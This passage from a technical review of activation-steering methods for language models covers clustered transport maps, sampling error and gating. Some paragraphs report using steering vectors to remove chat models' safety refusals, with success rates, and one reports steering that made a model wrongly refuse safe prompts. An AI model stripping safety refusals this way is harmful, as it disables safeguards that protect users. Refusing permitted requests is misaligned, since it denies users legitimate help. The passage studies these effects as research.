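| Model | Toxic, no edit | Toxic, Linear-AcT | Toxic, CHaRS | Perplexity, Linear-AcT | Perplexity, CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.93% | 0.67% | 0.53% | 14.6 | 15.1 |
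| Llama 3 8B | 4.80% | 1.93% | 1.23% | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.43% | 1.80% | 1.03% | 10.4 | 10.6 |

On Gemma-2-2B, the improvement is one to two texts per thousand, about as large as the variation between runs. It is clearer on the two larger models. Perplexity is higher than with Linear-AcT on all three models, although the paper describes general language ability as no worse.

The same method can also remove a model's refusals, which is an attack on its safety training. The researchers fitted CHaRS on 416 harmful and 512 harmless prompts and tested it on the remaining 104 harmful ones. Across seven chat models, adding the difference of means made the attack succeed on 74 to 95 percent of prompts. CHaRS raised this to between 80 and 98 percent, a gain of one to seven prompts per model. For two Qwen models, the reported CHaRS figure is the highest from a sweep over the number of clusters,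 which favours CHaRS because the single vector was tested only once.

An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B tested whether transport is needed to pair the clusters. With five clusters, the attack succeeded on 95 percent of prompts with the transport coupling, 77 percent when each cluster was paired with its nearest neighbour, and 42 percent when each was spread evenly over all the target clusters. But with the best number of clusters for each coupling, nearest-neighbour pairing reached 94 percent, one prompt fewer than transport. The advantage of transport was therefore mostly that it worked with five clusters, where the simpler pairings did much worse.

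The researchers also let each cluster have its own spread in every coordinate. This did not improve the results, and they suggest a lack of data may be the reason.

### When clustered steering is a mean shift

In October 2026, Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, asked how much of the effect of CHaRS comes from the clusters. The study begins with an identity: weighted by cluster size, the shifts average to the difference of means, whatever the coupling. The proof takes one line:

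Σ_i p_i D_i = Σ_i Σ_j π_ij ν_j − Σ_i p_i μ_i = Σ_j q_j ν_j − Σ_i p_i μ_i = m_Q − m_P.

The first step substitutes the definition of D_i. The second uses the requirement that a coupling send total mass q_j to target cluster j, so Σ_i π_ij = q_j. The third holds because the size-weighted average of the cluster means is the overall mean.

A clustered map can therefore differ from the plain shift only on activations whose weights w_i(x) differ from the cluster sizes p_i. With the default settings in the CHaRS code for toxicity, the weights barely differ from the cluster sizes. The code forms four clusters from averages over whole texts but edits individual tokens. The four centres lie close together and far from any single token, so each token is almost equally far from all four. On Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B, the weights of the median token were within 3 percent of the cluster sizes,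 and the average edit was within 3 percent of the difference of means.

The generated text shows the same thing. Makarov ran the CHaRS code at every layer and compared it with Mean-AcT, which adds the difference of means at every layer. The eight comparisons covered two models, two strengths, and both toxicity and perplexity. Makarov decided in advance to call the methods equivalent if the confidence interval for their relative difference lay within 10 percent for toxicity and 2 percent for perplexity. All eight comparisons met this standard.

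The result conflicts with the published advantage of CHaRS over Linear-AcT on Gemma-2-2B, a 21 percent reduction. Makarov did not see that advantage either, though the study used different classifiers and always chose the most likely next token instead of sampling. It did not test refusal removal or the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on which CHaRS had its largest gains. It also fitted each method only once, so the tests do not cover variation between fitting sets.

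Makarov then built a variant that can depart from the difference of means. It clusters individual tokens into 32 groups, uses a small ε, and gives most of the weight to the nearest clusters. The next table compares three maps with the difference of means at one layer and a strength of 3 (three times the fitted shift).

| Map | Toxicity, Gemma | Toxicity, Granite | Perplexity at equal toxicity, Gemma | Perplexity at equal toxicity, Granite |
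|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults | +2% | +1% | −1% | 0% |
| 32 clusters | −39% | −61% | −7% | −13% |
| Nearly constant map | −30% | −29% | −2% | −8% |

Over three random seeds for the clustering, the 32-cluster map left 37 to 39 percent less toxicity than the difference of means on Gemma and 51 to 61 percent less on Granite. The difference of means had already removed 85 percent of the toxicity on Gemma and 76 percent on Granite, so these further reductions apply to a small remainder. On Granite, the number of clearly toxic continuations fell from 128 to 30 out of 3,000. Two other toxicity classifiers confirmed the gain on Granite, but only one did on Gemma.

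Part of the gain may come from a better single direction rather than from treating tokens differently. The map in the last row uses the same clusters and coupling but spreads its weights widely and ignores cluster sizes, so it moves all tokens by almost the same vector. It still left about 30 percent less toxicity than the difference of means. On Gemma, the 32-cluster map did not reduce toxicity significantly more than this map at equal strength.

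A map that ignores cluster sizes is also unstable, because the identity no longer ties its average edit to the difference of means. Changing only the random seed of the clustering moved the average edit of such maps by 12 to 29 percent of its length. Makarov measured this at settings not in the table, and did not measure it for the 32-cluster map, which does use cluster sizes. That map's behavioural results were similar across the three seeds, but all three runs used the same fitting texts.

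The study also shows the effects of too much regularization. Makarov set ε to a multiple of the median squared distance between source and target centres. At a multiple of 0.01, each source cluster sent its mass to about two target clusters. At a multiple of 1, the value in the CHaRS code, each source cluster spread its mass over roughly 25 of the 32 target clusters, and the 32-cluster map produced repeated fragments at a strength of 3.

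The geometry suggests why. With a very large ε, every D_i points from the centre of cluster i to the overall mean of Q, so a token that follows only its own cluster's shift loses what distinguishes its cluster from the others. At a strength of 3, the edit also overshoots the mean and leaves the cluster's centre on the opposite side, twice as far away as it started. The CHaRS defaults avoid this because they treat all tokens nearly equally, which cancels the differences between the shifts.

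### Samples per cluster

Dividing the data among clusters makes each estimated shift less accurate. Suppose each side has n texts in K equal-sized clusters, all variances within a cluster are 1, and the coupling pairs the clusters one to one. Each shift then has an expected squared error of 4,608K/n. With 700 texts per side, this is 6.6 for one cluster, 26 for four and 211 for 32. If the true shift has length 12, its cosine with the estimate falls from 0.98 for one cluster to 0.92 for four and 0.64 for 32.

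These errors matter only if the map treats clusters differently. By the identity, the average of the shifts, weighted by cluster size, equals the difference of means and has the same small error. The CHaRS defaults behave like a mean shift, so they need no more data than one. Real clusters would also reduce the errors somewhat, since activations vary less within a cluster than overall.

k-means always returns K clusters, whether or not the data contain any. If toxic and non-toxic activations both follow the same standard Gaussian, dividing each set of 700 at random into four groups and pairing the groups arbitrarily gives shifts about 5 long, although the correct shift is 0. k-means does not divide at random, but it does look for groups that are far apart, so it can turn chance differences into apparent structure. A developer can check for this by fitting the clusters on two separate sets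 of texts and comparing the shifts for the same new activations.

The refusal experiments had little data per cluster. With 15 clusters, the number that worked best on Qwen2.5-3B, each cluster had on average 28 harmful prompts. Makarov used up to 16 tokens from each of 2,000 texts per side. That gives about 30,000 tokens per side, or more than 900 for each of the 32 clusters. But with the earlier correlation of 0.2 between tokens of the same text, these are equivalent to only about 7,900 independent tokens, or about 250 per cluster. The 32-cluster results therefore do not show that such a map would work when fitted on a few hundred texts.

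### Schrödinger bridges

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, from July 2026, couples individual activations instead of clusters. Its method, COBRAS, builds on a problem posed by Erwin Schrödinger about particles that move at random, starting in one distribution and ending in another. The solution, called the Schrödinger bridge, is the distribution over their paths that departs least from ordinary random motion while matching both ends. COBRAS scales all the activations to length 1, so that they lie on a sphere, then uses the unwanted ones as the start and the wanted ones as the end.

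The problem reduces to matching starting points with end points, which is entropic transport. COBRAS solves it with Sinkhorn's algorithm, using distances along the sphere. It then moves an activation in small steps towards nearby wanted examples and away from nearby unwanted ones, with weights that depend on the coupling, and finally restores the activation's original length. It uses this procedure instead of applying the entropic map.

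On TruthfulQA, COBRAS raised Llama 3.1 8B's combined truthfulness and informativeness score from 43 to 68 percent. Adding the difference of means gave 61 percent, and Linear-AcT gave 51 percent. COBRAS also had the lowest toxicity on three of the four models tested.

The edit that produced these scores also cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 49 to 1 percent. COBRAS therefore includes a gate that weakens or switches off the edit when a prompt's activation lies far from the fitting data. With the gate, GSM8K accuracy returned to 49 percent and the TruthfulQA score fell only to 65 percent. A simpler gate, based on the distance to nearby unwanted examples, also restored accuracy for the difference of means, from 16 to 49 percent. Much of the benefit therefore comes from recognizing where the fitted edit does not apply, which does not require an accurate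 transport map.

Little is known about how much data COBRAS needs. The TruthfulQA experiments use 5,918 question-answer pairs and fit on about half of them at a time. These come from only about 400 questions, and answers to the same question are probably similar, so the effective sample is smaller than 3,000. One test used a quarter of the data and fewer steps per edit, and the score fell by 1.8 points. Because both changed at once, the test does not isolate the effect of sample size, but it suggests that the score does not depend strongly on it.

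More data also requires more computation, since Sinkhorn's algorithm uses the distance between every wanted and every unwanted activation. Doubling both sets quadruples the number of distances.

The paper's main theorem is that, as ε grows with the samples fixed, the direction of the edit approaches the one in which the estimated density of wanted activations rises fastest relative to that of unwanted ones. The paper leaves open whether this estimated direction approaches the true one as the number of samples grows. Density estimation also suffers from the curse of dimensionality. For twice-differentiable densities, the worst-case squared error falls as n^(−4/(d+4)), which is 0.99 for 3,000 samples at Llama 3.1 8B's width of 4,096. A poor density estimate can still give a useful direction, as a mean shift often does, so the benchmark scores are not evidence that COBRAS has estimated the bridge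 accurately.

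## How errors in the map reach the model's behaviour

A fitted map can be inaccurate and still produce the behaviour a developer wants. Later layers amplify some of its errors and shrink others, and an error can reach the output without changing which word the model writes.

### Errors that accumulate

Suppose a developer puts a map before every layer. Compare this model with an ideal version whose maps T come from unlimited data, and let e_k be the distance between their activations for the same text after layer k. If the activations entering the next map are x̂ in the fitted model and x in the ideal one, the triangle inequality gives

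‖T̂(x̂) − T(x)‖ ≤ ‖T̂(x̂) − T(x̂)‖ + ‖T(x̂) − T(x)‖.

The first term on the right is the new map error, δ_k. The second term equals the gap from the previous layer, e_(k−1), if the map is a constant shift, but can be larger if the map stretches distances.

The layer then processes both activations. Its Lipschitz constant L_k is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs, so for constant shifts

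e_k ≤ L_k · (e_(k−1) + δ_k).

If the gap starts at zero and every layer has the same L and δ, the gap after K layers is at most δ · (L + L² + … + L^K). The table gives this bound for 26 layers, the depth of Gemma-2-2B, with a map error of 1 at each layer.

| Lipschitz constant | Largest possible final gap |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 26 |
| 1.1 | 120 |
| 1.5 | about 114,000 |

With a constant of 1.1, an error made before the first layer can grow to 11.9 times its original size, while one made before the last layer can grow to only 1.1 times. Errors in early maps therefore matter most in the worst case.

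The bound is too loose to guarantee anything at realistic sample sizes. In the earlier unit-variance example, a shift fitted on 32 texts per side is off by about 12. Even with a constant of 1, the bound after 26 layers is 312, while a typical activation is only 48 from the mean. If real errors grew this fast, models steered with so few texts would presumably produce nonsense, but they usually write fluently.

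### Why real errors grow more slowly

A layer's Lipschitz constant measures only how much the layer stretches distances along the direction it stretches most. Suppose a layer multiplies distances by 10 along one direction and leaves them unchanged along the other 2,303. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, but an error spread evenly over all directions grows by only about 2 percent.

Multiplying the constants also assumes that each layer stretches the same direction as the one before. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, the product of their constants is 4, but the two layers together leave every distance unchanged.

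Errors from different layers may also partly cancel. If they pointed in independent random directions, their sum for a constant of 1.1 would be about 28 instead of 120. But the maps at all layers usually come from the same texts, so an unusual text can cause related errors in all of them. Fitting the maps in sequence helps reduce errors that shift all texts equally, because each new map can correct the average shift left by earlier ones.

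*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) replaces the product of constants with the layers' Jacobians. A Jacobian is the matrix that best approximates a layer's response to small changes around a given activation. Multiplying the Jacobians preserves information about direction, and the remaining error at each layer grows with the square of the deviation, so the bound works best for small errors.

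In one experiment, 50 Jacobians were sampled at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, and the similarity of their strongest directions was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same subject, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. So an error that grows on one prompt will often grow similarly on another, though less predictably in the middle layers, and it can become large even where the similarity is high.

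The resulting bound held at every layer in ten test runs. However, Skifstad and colleagues estimated each layer's nonlinearity from the largest value they observed, so an unusual prompt could still exceed the bound.

Later layers can also correct an error. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which turn masked text into finished text over many steps. The researchers changed the activations at layer 6 to alter the model's internal estimate of how far this process had advanced. By the last layers, linear probes gave almost the same readings as in the unmodified model, except after extreme changes. The probes measured only this estimate, so other effects may have remained. A drawback is that the correction also removed the effect of deliberate steering at early layers.

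Later layers may not correct an error in the map, because skip connections add each layer's input to its output and so carry the error forward. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) divides a steering vector's effect on the output scores into two parts, one from the vector itself, carried to the end by the skip connections, and one from the later layers' response to it. An error disappears only if the later layers' response cancels the part carried forward.

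### Which errors change the output

The length of an error matters less than how the output responds to it. Let ℓ(v) be the average loss when a developer steers with the vector v, for example the negative log-probability of a desired answer. Let e be the sampling error in the fitted vector, with covariance matrix C. Because the difference of means is correct on average, the first-order effect of e averages to zero over many fitting sets, which leaves

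E ℓ(v + e) ≈ ℓ(v) + ½ tr(HC).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves as v moves along each eigenvector. On average, noise does the most harm along directions of high positive curvature and none along directions where the loss is flat.

With unit variances and n independent texts per side, C is (2/n) times the identity matrix, so the expected harm is tr(H)/n. If the curvature is 0.1 along 15 directions and zero elsewhere, the expected harm is 0.05 with 32 texts and 0.002 with 700. If the curvature is 0.1 along all 2,304 directions, the expected harm is 7.2 with 32 texts and 0.33 with 700. A wider model therefore increases the expected harm only to the extent that the output responds to the extra directions.

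A developer fits only one vector, though, and for that vector the first-order effect is not zero. Its standard deviation is √(gᵀCg), where g is the gradient of the loss, and this shrinks only as 1/√n. The effect is about as likely to improve the behaviour as to worsen it, which is one reason two equally careful fits can give different results.

Doubling an intervention's strength doubles the sampling error that enters the model and quadruples the second-order harm, so keeping that harm constant takes four times as many texts. Bas and Novak (2025) observed a pattern consistent with this in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. With few examples, trait expression peaked at a low strength, while vectors fitted on more examples worked at higher strengths.

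### Sharp directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature directly in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment, flattery, toxicity and refusal, at three layers per model, which gave 36 conditions. For each task they computed a difference of means from 20 contrasting pairs. They then used 12 other prompts to find the 15 directions along which the loss at the first generated token curved most, which they call the sharp directions.

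Only 1 to 5 percent of the steering vector's squared length lay in the sharp directions. When Azizi and colleagues steered with this component alone, the model favoured the unwanted first token on 53 to 100 percent of inputs, depending on the condition.

These percentages overstate how harmful the component is within the original vector. The researchers rescaled the component to the vector's full length before using it, which makes a component with 1 to 5 percent of the squared length 4.5 to 10 times longer. Their measure also counts every input on which the steered model prefers the unwanted token, even if the unsteered model already did. Random directions gave rates of 60 to 86 percent in most conditions, and the sharp component's rate was 86 percent or lower in 19 of the 36 conditions.

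Removing the sharp component gives clearer evidence, because the vector then worked better in all 25 conditions where the models wrote longer texts. For example, Qwen2.5-7B refused 78 percent of harmful requests without steering. Steering with the difference of means, which should have strengthened refusal, lowered this to between 36 and 44 percent, and removing the component raised it to between 88 and 98 percent. At one layer, removing a single direction out of 3,584 raised refusals from 44 to 90 percent.

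The evidence suggests that this component is not just sampling noise from fitting on only 20 pairs. Noise spread evenly over all directions would put only about 0.4 percent of its squared length into the 15 sharp directions. Even if the whole vector were noise, the noise variance in those directions would have to be between 2.5 and 13 times the average to account for the measured share.

Sampling noise is largest where activations vary most. Azizi and colleagues compared the sharp directions with the 15 leading principal components for one model, task and layer, and found that the two overlap about as much as random subspaces would. In that case, at least, there is no obvious reason to expect the noise to concentrate in the sharp directions.

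The researchers conclude that sharp directions are "noise, not signal" in their effect on behaviour. When they reversed the vectors to make Qwen comply with harmful requests, the sharp component alone achieved 2 percent full compliance, the same as no steering, while the vector without it achieved 66 percent. They attribute this to the sharp directions encoding surface features, such as wording and response format, that happen to differ between the two sides of the fitting set. More pairs would remove such a difference if it is accidental, but more pairs of the same kind would preserve it if it comes from how the developer wrote them.

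To distinguish noise from the reproducible part of a vector, a developer could fit vectors on two separate sets of pairs, project both onto the same sharp directions, and take the dot product of the projections. Independent noise contributes zero on average, so the average dot product over many splits estimates the squared length of the reproducible part. Azizi and colleagues repeated one experiment with 200 evaluation prompts instead of 50, but they do not report varying the fitting pairs.

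Another result seems to conflict with removing sharp directions. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear classifiers to the 128 directions that can most affect later computation. This improved steering by a median of 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, and lowered detection accuracy only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. Both findings could hold if steering needs directions that affect later layers, but a few of the most sensitive directions have erratic effects. The methods also started from different vectors, and the restricted classifiers often did no better than a plain difference of means.

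### Stable vectors that steer unreliably

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied how sample size affects the steering vector. The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, each question with two possible answers. For every set, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations, then drew 25 subsets of each size tested, from 15 to 150 pairs, and computed a vector from each subset. For most sets, the cosine similarity between these vectors and the reference exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

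These figures overstate the accuracy because the reference contains the subsets. Let s be the total variance of the paired differences divided by the squared length of their true mean. The expected agreement between a vector from m pairs and the 500-pair reference is then approximately

√((1 + s/500) / (1 + s/m)),

while the cosine with the true mean is about 1/√(1 + s/m). An observed 0.9 with 100 pairs corresponds to a true cosine of 0.87, and 0.95 with 150 pairs to 0.93. The correction is small here, but it can be large. If the true difference were zero, subsets of 100 pairs would still have a cosine of about 0.45 with the reference.

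Despite this stability, the vectors steered unreliably. Braun fitted each one on 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. On about a third of the questions overall, steering made the desired answer less likely relative to the alternative. The share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across the 36 sets.

Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours would fail. One was directional agreement, the average cosine between the paired differences and their mean. The other was the separation of the two classes along the steering vector, which Braun measured as the distance between their means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Effects were weaker and reversals more common when either measure was low.

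Low directional agreement also makes a mean harder to estimate, but the vector lengths in the thesis suggest that sampling error was small. An individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable sets and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences in a set have about the same length, a ratio of 4 implies a cosine of 0.97 between the vector from 250 pairs and the true mean, and a ratio of 6 implies 0.94. The vectors thus pointed close to the true difference of means even for behaviours on which they failed about half the time.

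Braun fitted steering vectors to pairs in seven prompt formats, some of which added instructions or worked examples. For most question sets, some formats needed only 10 pairs to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the reference vector. Yet no format steered clearly better than the others, and steering moved the model in the wrong direction on 29 to 43 percent of test questions. Cosine similarities between vectors from different formats were as low as 0.07, but the vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

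Braun attributes most of the failures to approximation error, because a constant vector cannot represent a behaviour that needs different changes on different inputs. This explanation fits the evidence well, but a stable vector could also fail because it represents something other than the behaviour.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a similar link between class separation and steering success in six newer models and 38 data sets. They measured separation with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference between the class means divided by the total variance of both classes. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, the rate at which the desired answer became more likely as they increased the steering strength.

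For a ratio of 0.01, the earlier formula gives a cosine between the fitted and true vectors of 0.49 with 32 independent texts per side and 0.94 with 700. In synthetic data with a planted direction, the measured ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference of means recovered that direction.

That makes sampling error a possible explanation for poor steering, but the ratio is also high when one shift describes most texts well. The correlation may also be partly mechanical. The ratio's numerator is the vector's squared length, and a longer vector moves activations further per unit of strength unless the researchers first scale all vectors to the same length. Varying n for the same behaviour would help separate these explanations, because it changes the accuracy of the fit but not the underlying ratio.

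Bas and Novak found no such link across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation between separation and steering success was −0.045, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.24. But they describe "separation" inconsistently, in one passage as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the texts used for fitting expressed the trait. They also rated free text with a judge model, whereas the other two studies measured the probabilities of fixed answers. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the geometric predictors, but it is a reason not to rely on them for open-ended generation.

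### Directions that detect but do not control

A direction can separate two kinds of text perfectly and still be useless for steering, because later layers may not use it or may respond to it unexpectedly.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a family of directions between the difference of means and a discriminant that also accounts for covariance. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detection was not the best for steering. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means. Sampling error may contribute to this mismatch, because the covariance adjustment requires inverting a matrix that is hard to estimate from few texts.

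*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. Steering with the direction that best separated the classes gave a steering score of 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition, while steering with the average of several classifiers' directions gave a score of 0.530.

Adding a vector that points towards texts with a concept sometimes suppresses that concept. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) looked for such vectors in the outputs of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They found them for all 15 combinations of three models and five concepts. In 97 percent of comparisons, one such vector in Qwen 2.5 14B ranked a text that favoured wealth-seeking above one that did not, but adding the vector steadily reduced wealth-seeking answers.

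The average effect here has the wrong sign, so a more precise estimate of the same vector would only make the wrong effect more consistent. In Braun's study, by contrast, the effect reversed for only some inputs.

Torop and colleagues can often detect inverted steering vectors without generating text. They steer one head and check whether later heads that also detect the concept move towards it or away from it. The sign of the average response correctly classified 82 percent of 90 selected vectors as normal or inverted. Reversing the vectors flagged as inverted improved inference-time intervention in 27 of 30 experiments.

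A developer should measure the separation between positive and negative activations on new texts before drawing any conclusion from it. Braun's discriminant analysis found no overlap between the two, even for behaviours that were hard to steer, but it used the same 500 activations of each kind for fitting and plotting. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear classifier can perfectly separate 1,000 points in general position, whatever their labels.

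### Telling the causes apart

Poor steering can come from sampling error, the wrong kind of map, a difference between the fitting and test texts, or a direction that does not control the behaviour. Changing the experiment affects each of these problems differently.

| Cause | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Sampling error | Maps fitted on separate sets of equal size behave differently, and the results improve as the sets grow |
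| Wrong kind of map | With ample data, a richer map works better on new texts from the same source |
| Distribution shift | The map works on new texts from the fitting source but fails on texts from elsewhere |
| Non-causal direction | The direction separates new texts, but exchanging the component along it between wanted and unwanted texts does not exchange the behaviour |

A developer can combine these tests in one experiment by fitting several kinds of map on separate sets of, say, 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 texts, and repeating each fit several times. The developer then tests every map on the same two groups of prompts, one from the source of the fitting texts and one from elsewhere. The strength should be fixed or tuned on separate prompts, because a poorly chosen strength can look like any of these failures.

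If the second-order approximation holds, the average failure rate with n texts should be close to a + b/n, where a is the rate that would remain with unlimited data and b/n is the part due to sampling error. In the earlier comparison on Gemma-2-2B, toxicity fell from 7.8 to 6.1 percent under Linear-AcT, and from 7.2 to 2.7 percent under inference-time intervention, when the sample grew from 32 to 1,024 sentences per side. By the formula, sampling error at 32 sentences would account for about 1.8 of the 7.8 points for Linear-AcT and about 4.6 of the 7.2 points for inference-time intervention. Two sample sizes are too few to test the formula, but the results suggest that sampling error can be a small part of the problem for one method and most of it for another.

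None of the studies here runs the whole experiment. Braun's results come closest, and suggest that sampling error is not the main cause of failure with 250 pairs. Sampling error is harder to rule out as the main cause with 20 or 32 pairs. At a length ratio of 4, the expected cosine is 0.76 with 20 pairs and 0.83 with 32.

### Rare inputs

A random sample of texts used to fit the map can miss rare kinds of text, just as a test set can miss rare failures. If a kind of text has a frequency of 0.1 percent, a sample of 700 texts has only about an even chance of including it. A 95 percent chance of including at least one example takes about 3,000 texts, and an average of 32 examples takes 32,000.

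Average risk hides errors on such texts, but a model that answers a million prompts from the source distribution will still receive about a thousand of them. People trying to break a model's safeguards can also choose rare prompts deliberately, in which case the frequency of those prompts in the fitting data does not predict how often they will occur.

Collecting more random texts may not fix the map. Suppose ordinary toxic texts need a shift of length 12, and a rare kind needs a shift of the same length in a perpendicular direction. Even with unlimited data, the rare texts contribute only 0.1 percent of the difference of means, so steering moves them only about 0.012 units in the direction they need. It leaves them about 17 units from where they should be, compared with 12 without steering. A clustered map could give them their own shift, but only if the clustering isolates them and the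 sample contains enough of them to estimate that shift.

In the curvature study, Azizi and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on 100 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a process in Linux. The model wrongly refused 4 percent of them without steering and 16 percent when steered with the difference of means. At twice the strength, it fully refused 53 percent. An ordinary test on a random sample of user requests would include few prompts like these, so its average result could remain good despite such failures.

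Testing chosen categories separately takes far fewer texts than waiting for them to appear in a random sample. If 300 prompts of one kind produce no failures, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate for that kind is below about 1 percent. If that kind makes up 0.1 percent of texts, finding 300 examples by random sampling would take about 300,000 texts. But the developer has to think of the category first, and the most dangerous failures may be of a kind nobody has considered.

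### Steering only where it is needed

Most text that passes through a deployed model is harmless and needs no correction, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues multiply each edit by h, a classifier's estimated probability that the token is of the unwanted kind.

The gate also multiplies the map's error by h. If a shift has a squared error of 144 and h is 0.05 on a harmless text, the squared error that enters the model is 0.36. On an unwanted text with h near 1, almost the whole error remains. Gating therefore limits the damage to harmless text but does not make the map more accurate on the text where it applies.

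The classifier also has to learn from few texts. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fitted it on 32 toxic sentences and 32 control sentences, which represent text that should stay unchanged. They first reduced each activation to five principal components to keep the classifier from separating the two sets by noise. This makes the fit more stable, but the classifier fails if the relevant difference lies outside those components.

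The table compares the gate with three other methods that adapt to the input. CAST compares activations with a stored direction to determine whether to steer. MERA adjusts the edit according to the distance from a classifier's boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a matrix intended to leave harmless activations unchanged. The figures are percentages of toxic continuations, with the same limits on lost performance for every method.

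| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.5 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| CAST | 14.1 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 4.6 | 13.2 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 6.9 | 11.4 | 16.3 |
| Difference of means with gate | 3.5 | 8.6 | 9.8 |

The number of values in AlphaSteer's matrix grows with the square of the width, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest that this makes it prone to overfitting when data are scarce. A gate has only one weight per coordinate plus a constant, or five weights plus a constant after the reduction.

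A more gradual approach is to measure how far each activation is from a target and correct only the difference. Skifstad and colleagues use the edit

u = (β* − v · z) · Kv,

where z is the current activation, v is the normalized difference of means, β* is the desired value along v, and K is a matrix that they compute from the layers' Jacobians to anticipate how the edit will spread. An activation already at the target stays unchanged. On Gemma-2-2B, this lowered toxic continuations from 4.16 to 0.18 percent, compared with 0.50 percent for Mean-AcT. However, the perplexity of the generated text rose from 9.0 to 12.3, while under Mean-AcT it was 8.7.

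The feedback corrects errors only along v, which the developer still has to estimate. If half of the fitted vector's squared length is sampling noise, as in the example with 32 texts, the controller measures and corrects errors partly along the wrong direction.

Rare inputs are difficult for a gate, as they are for a map, because the training sample may contain few or no examples like them. A classifier trained on 32 toxic sentences may classify an unfamiliar kind of toxic text as harmless, so the gate stays nearly closed and the model behaves much as it would without the intervention. This avoids a badly fitted edit but leaves the harmful behaviour in place.
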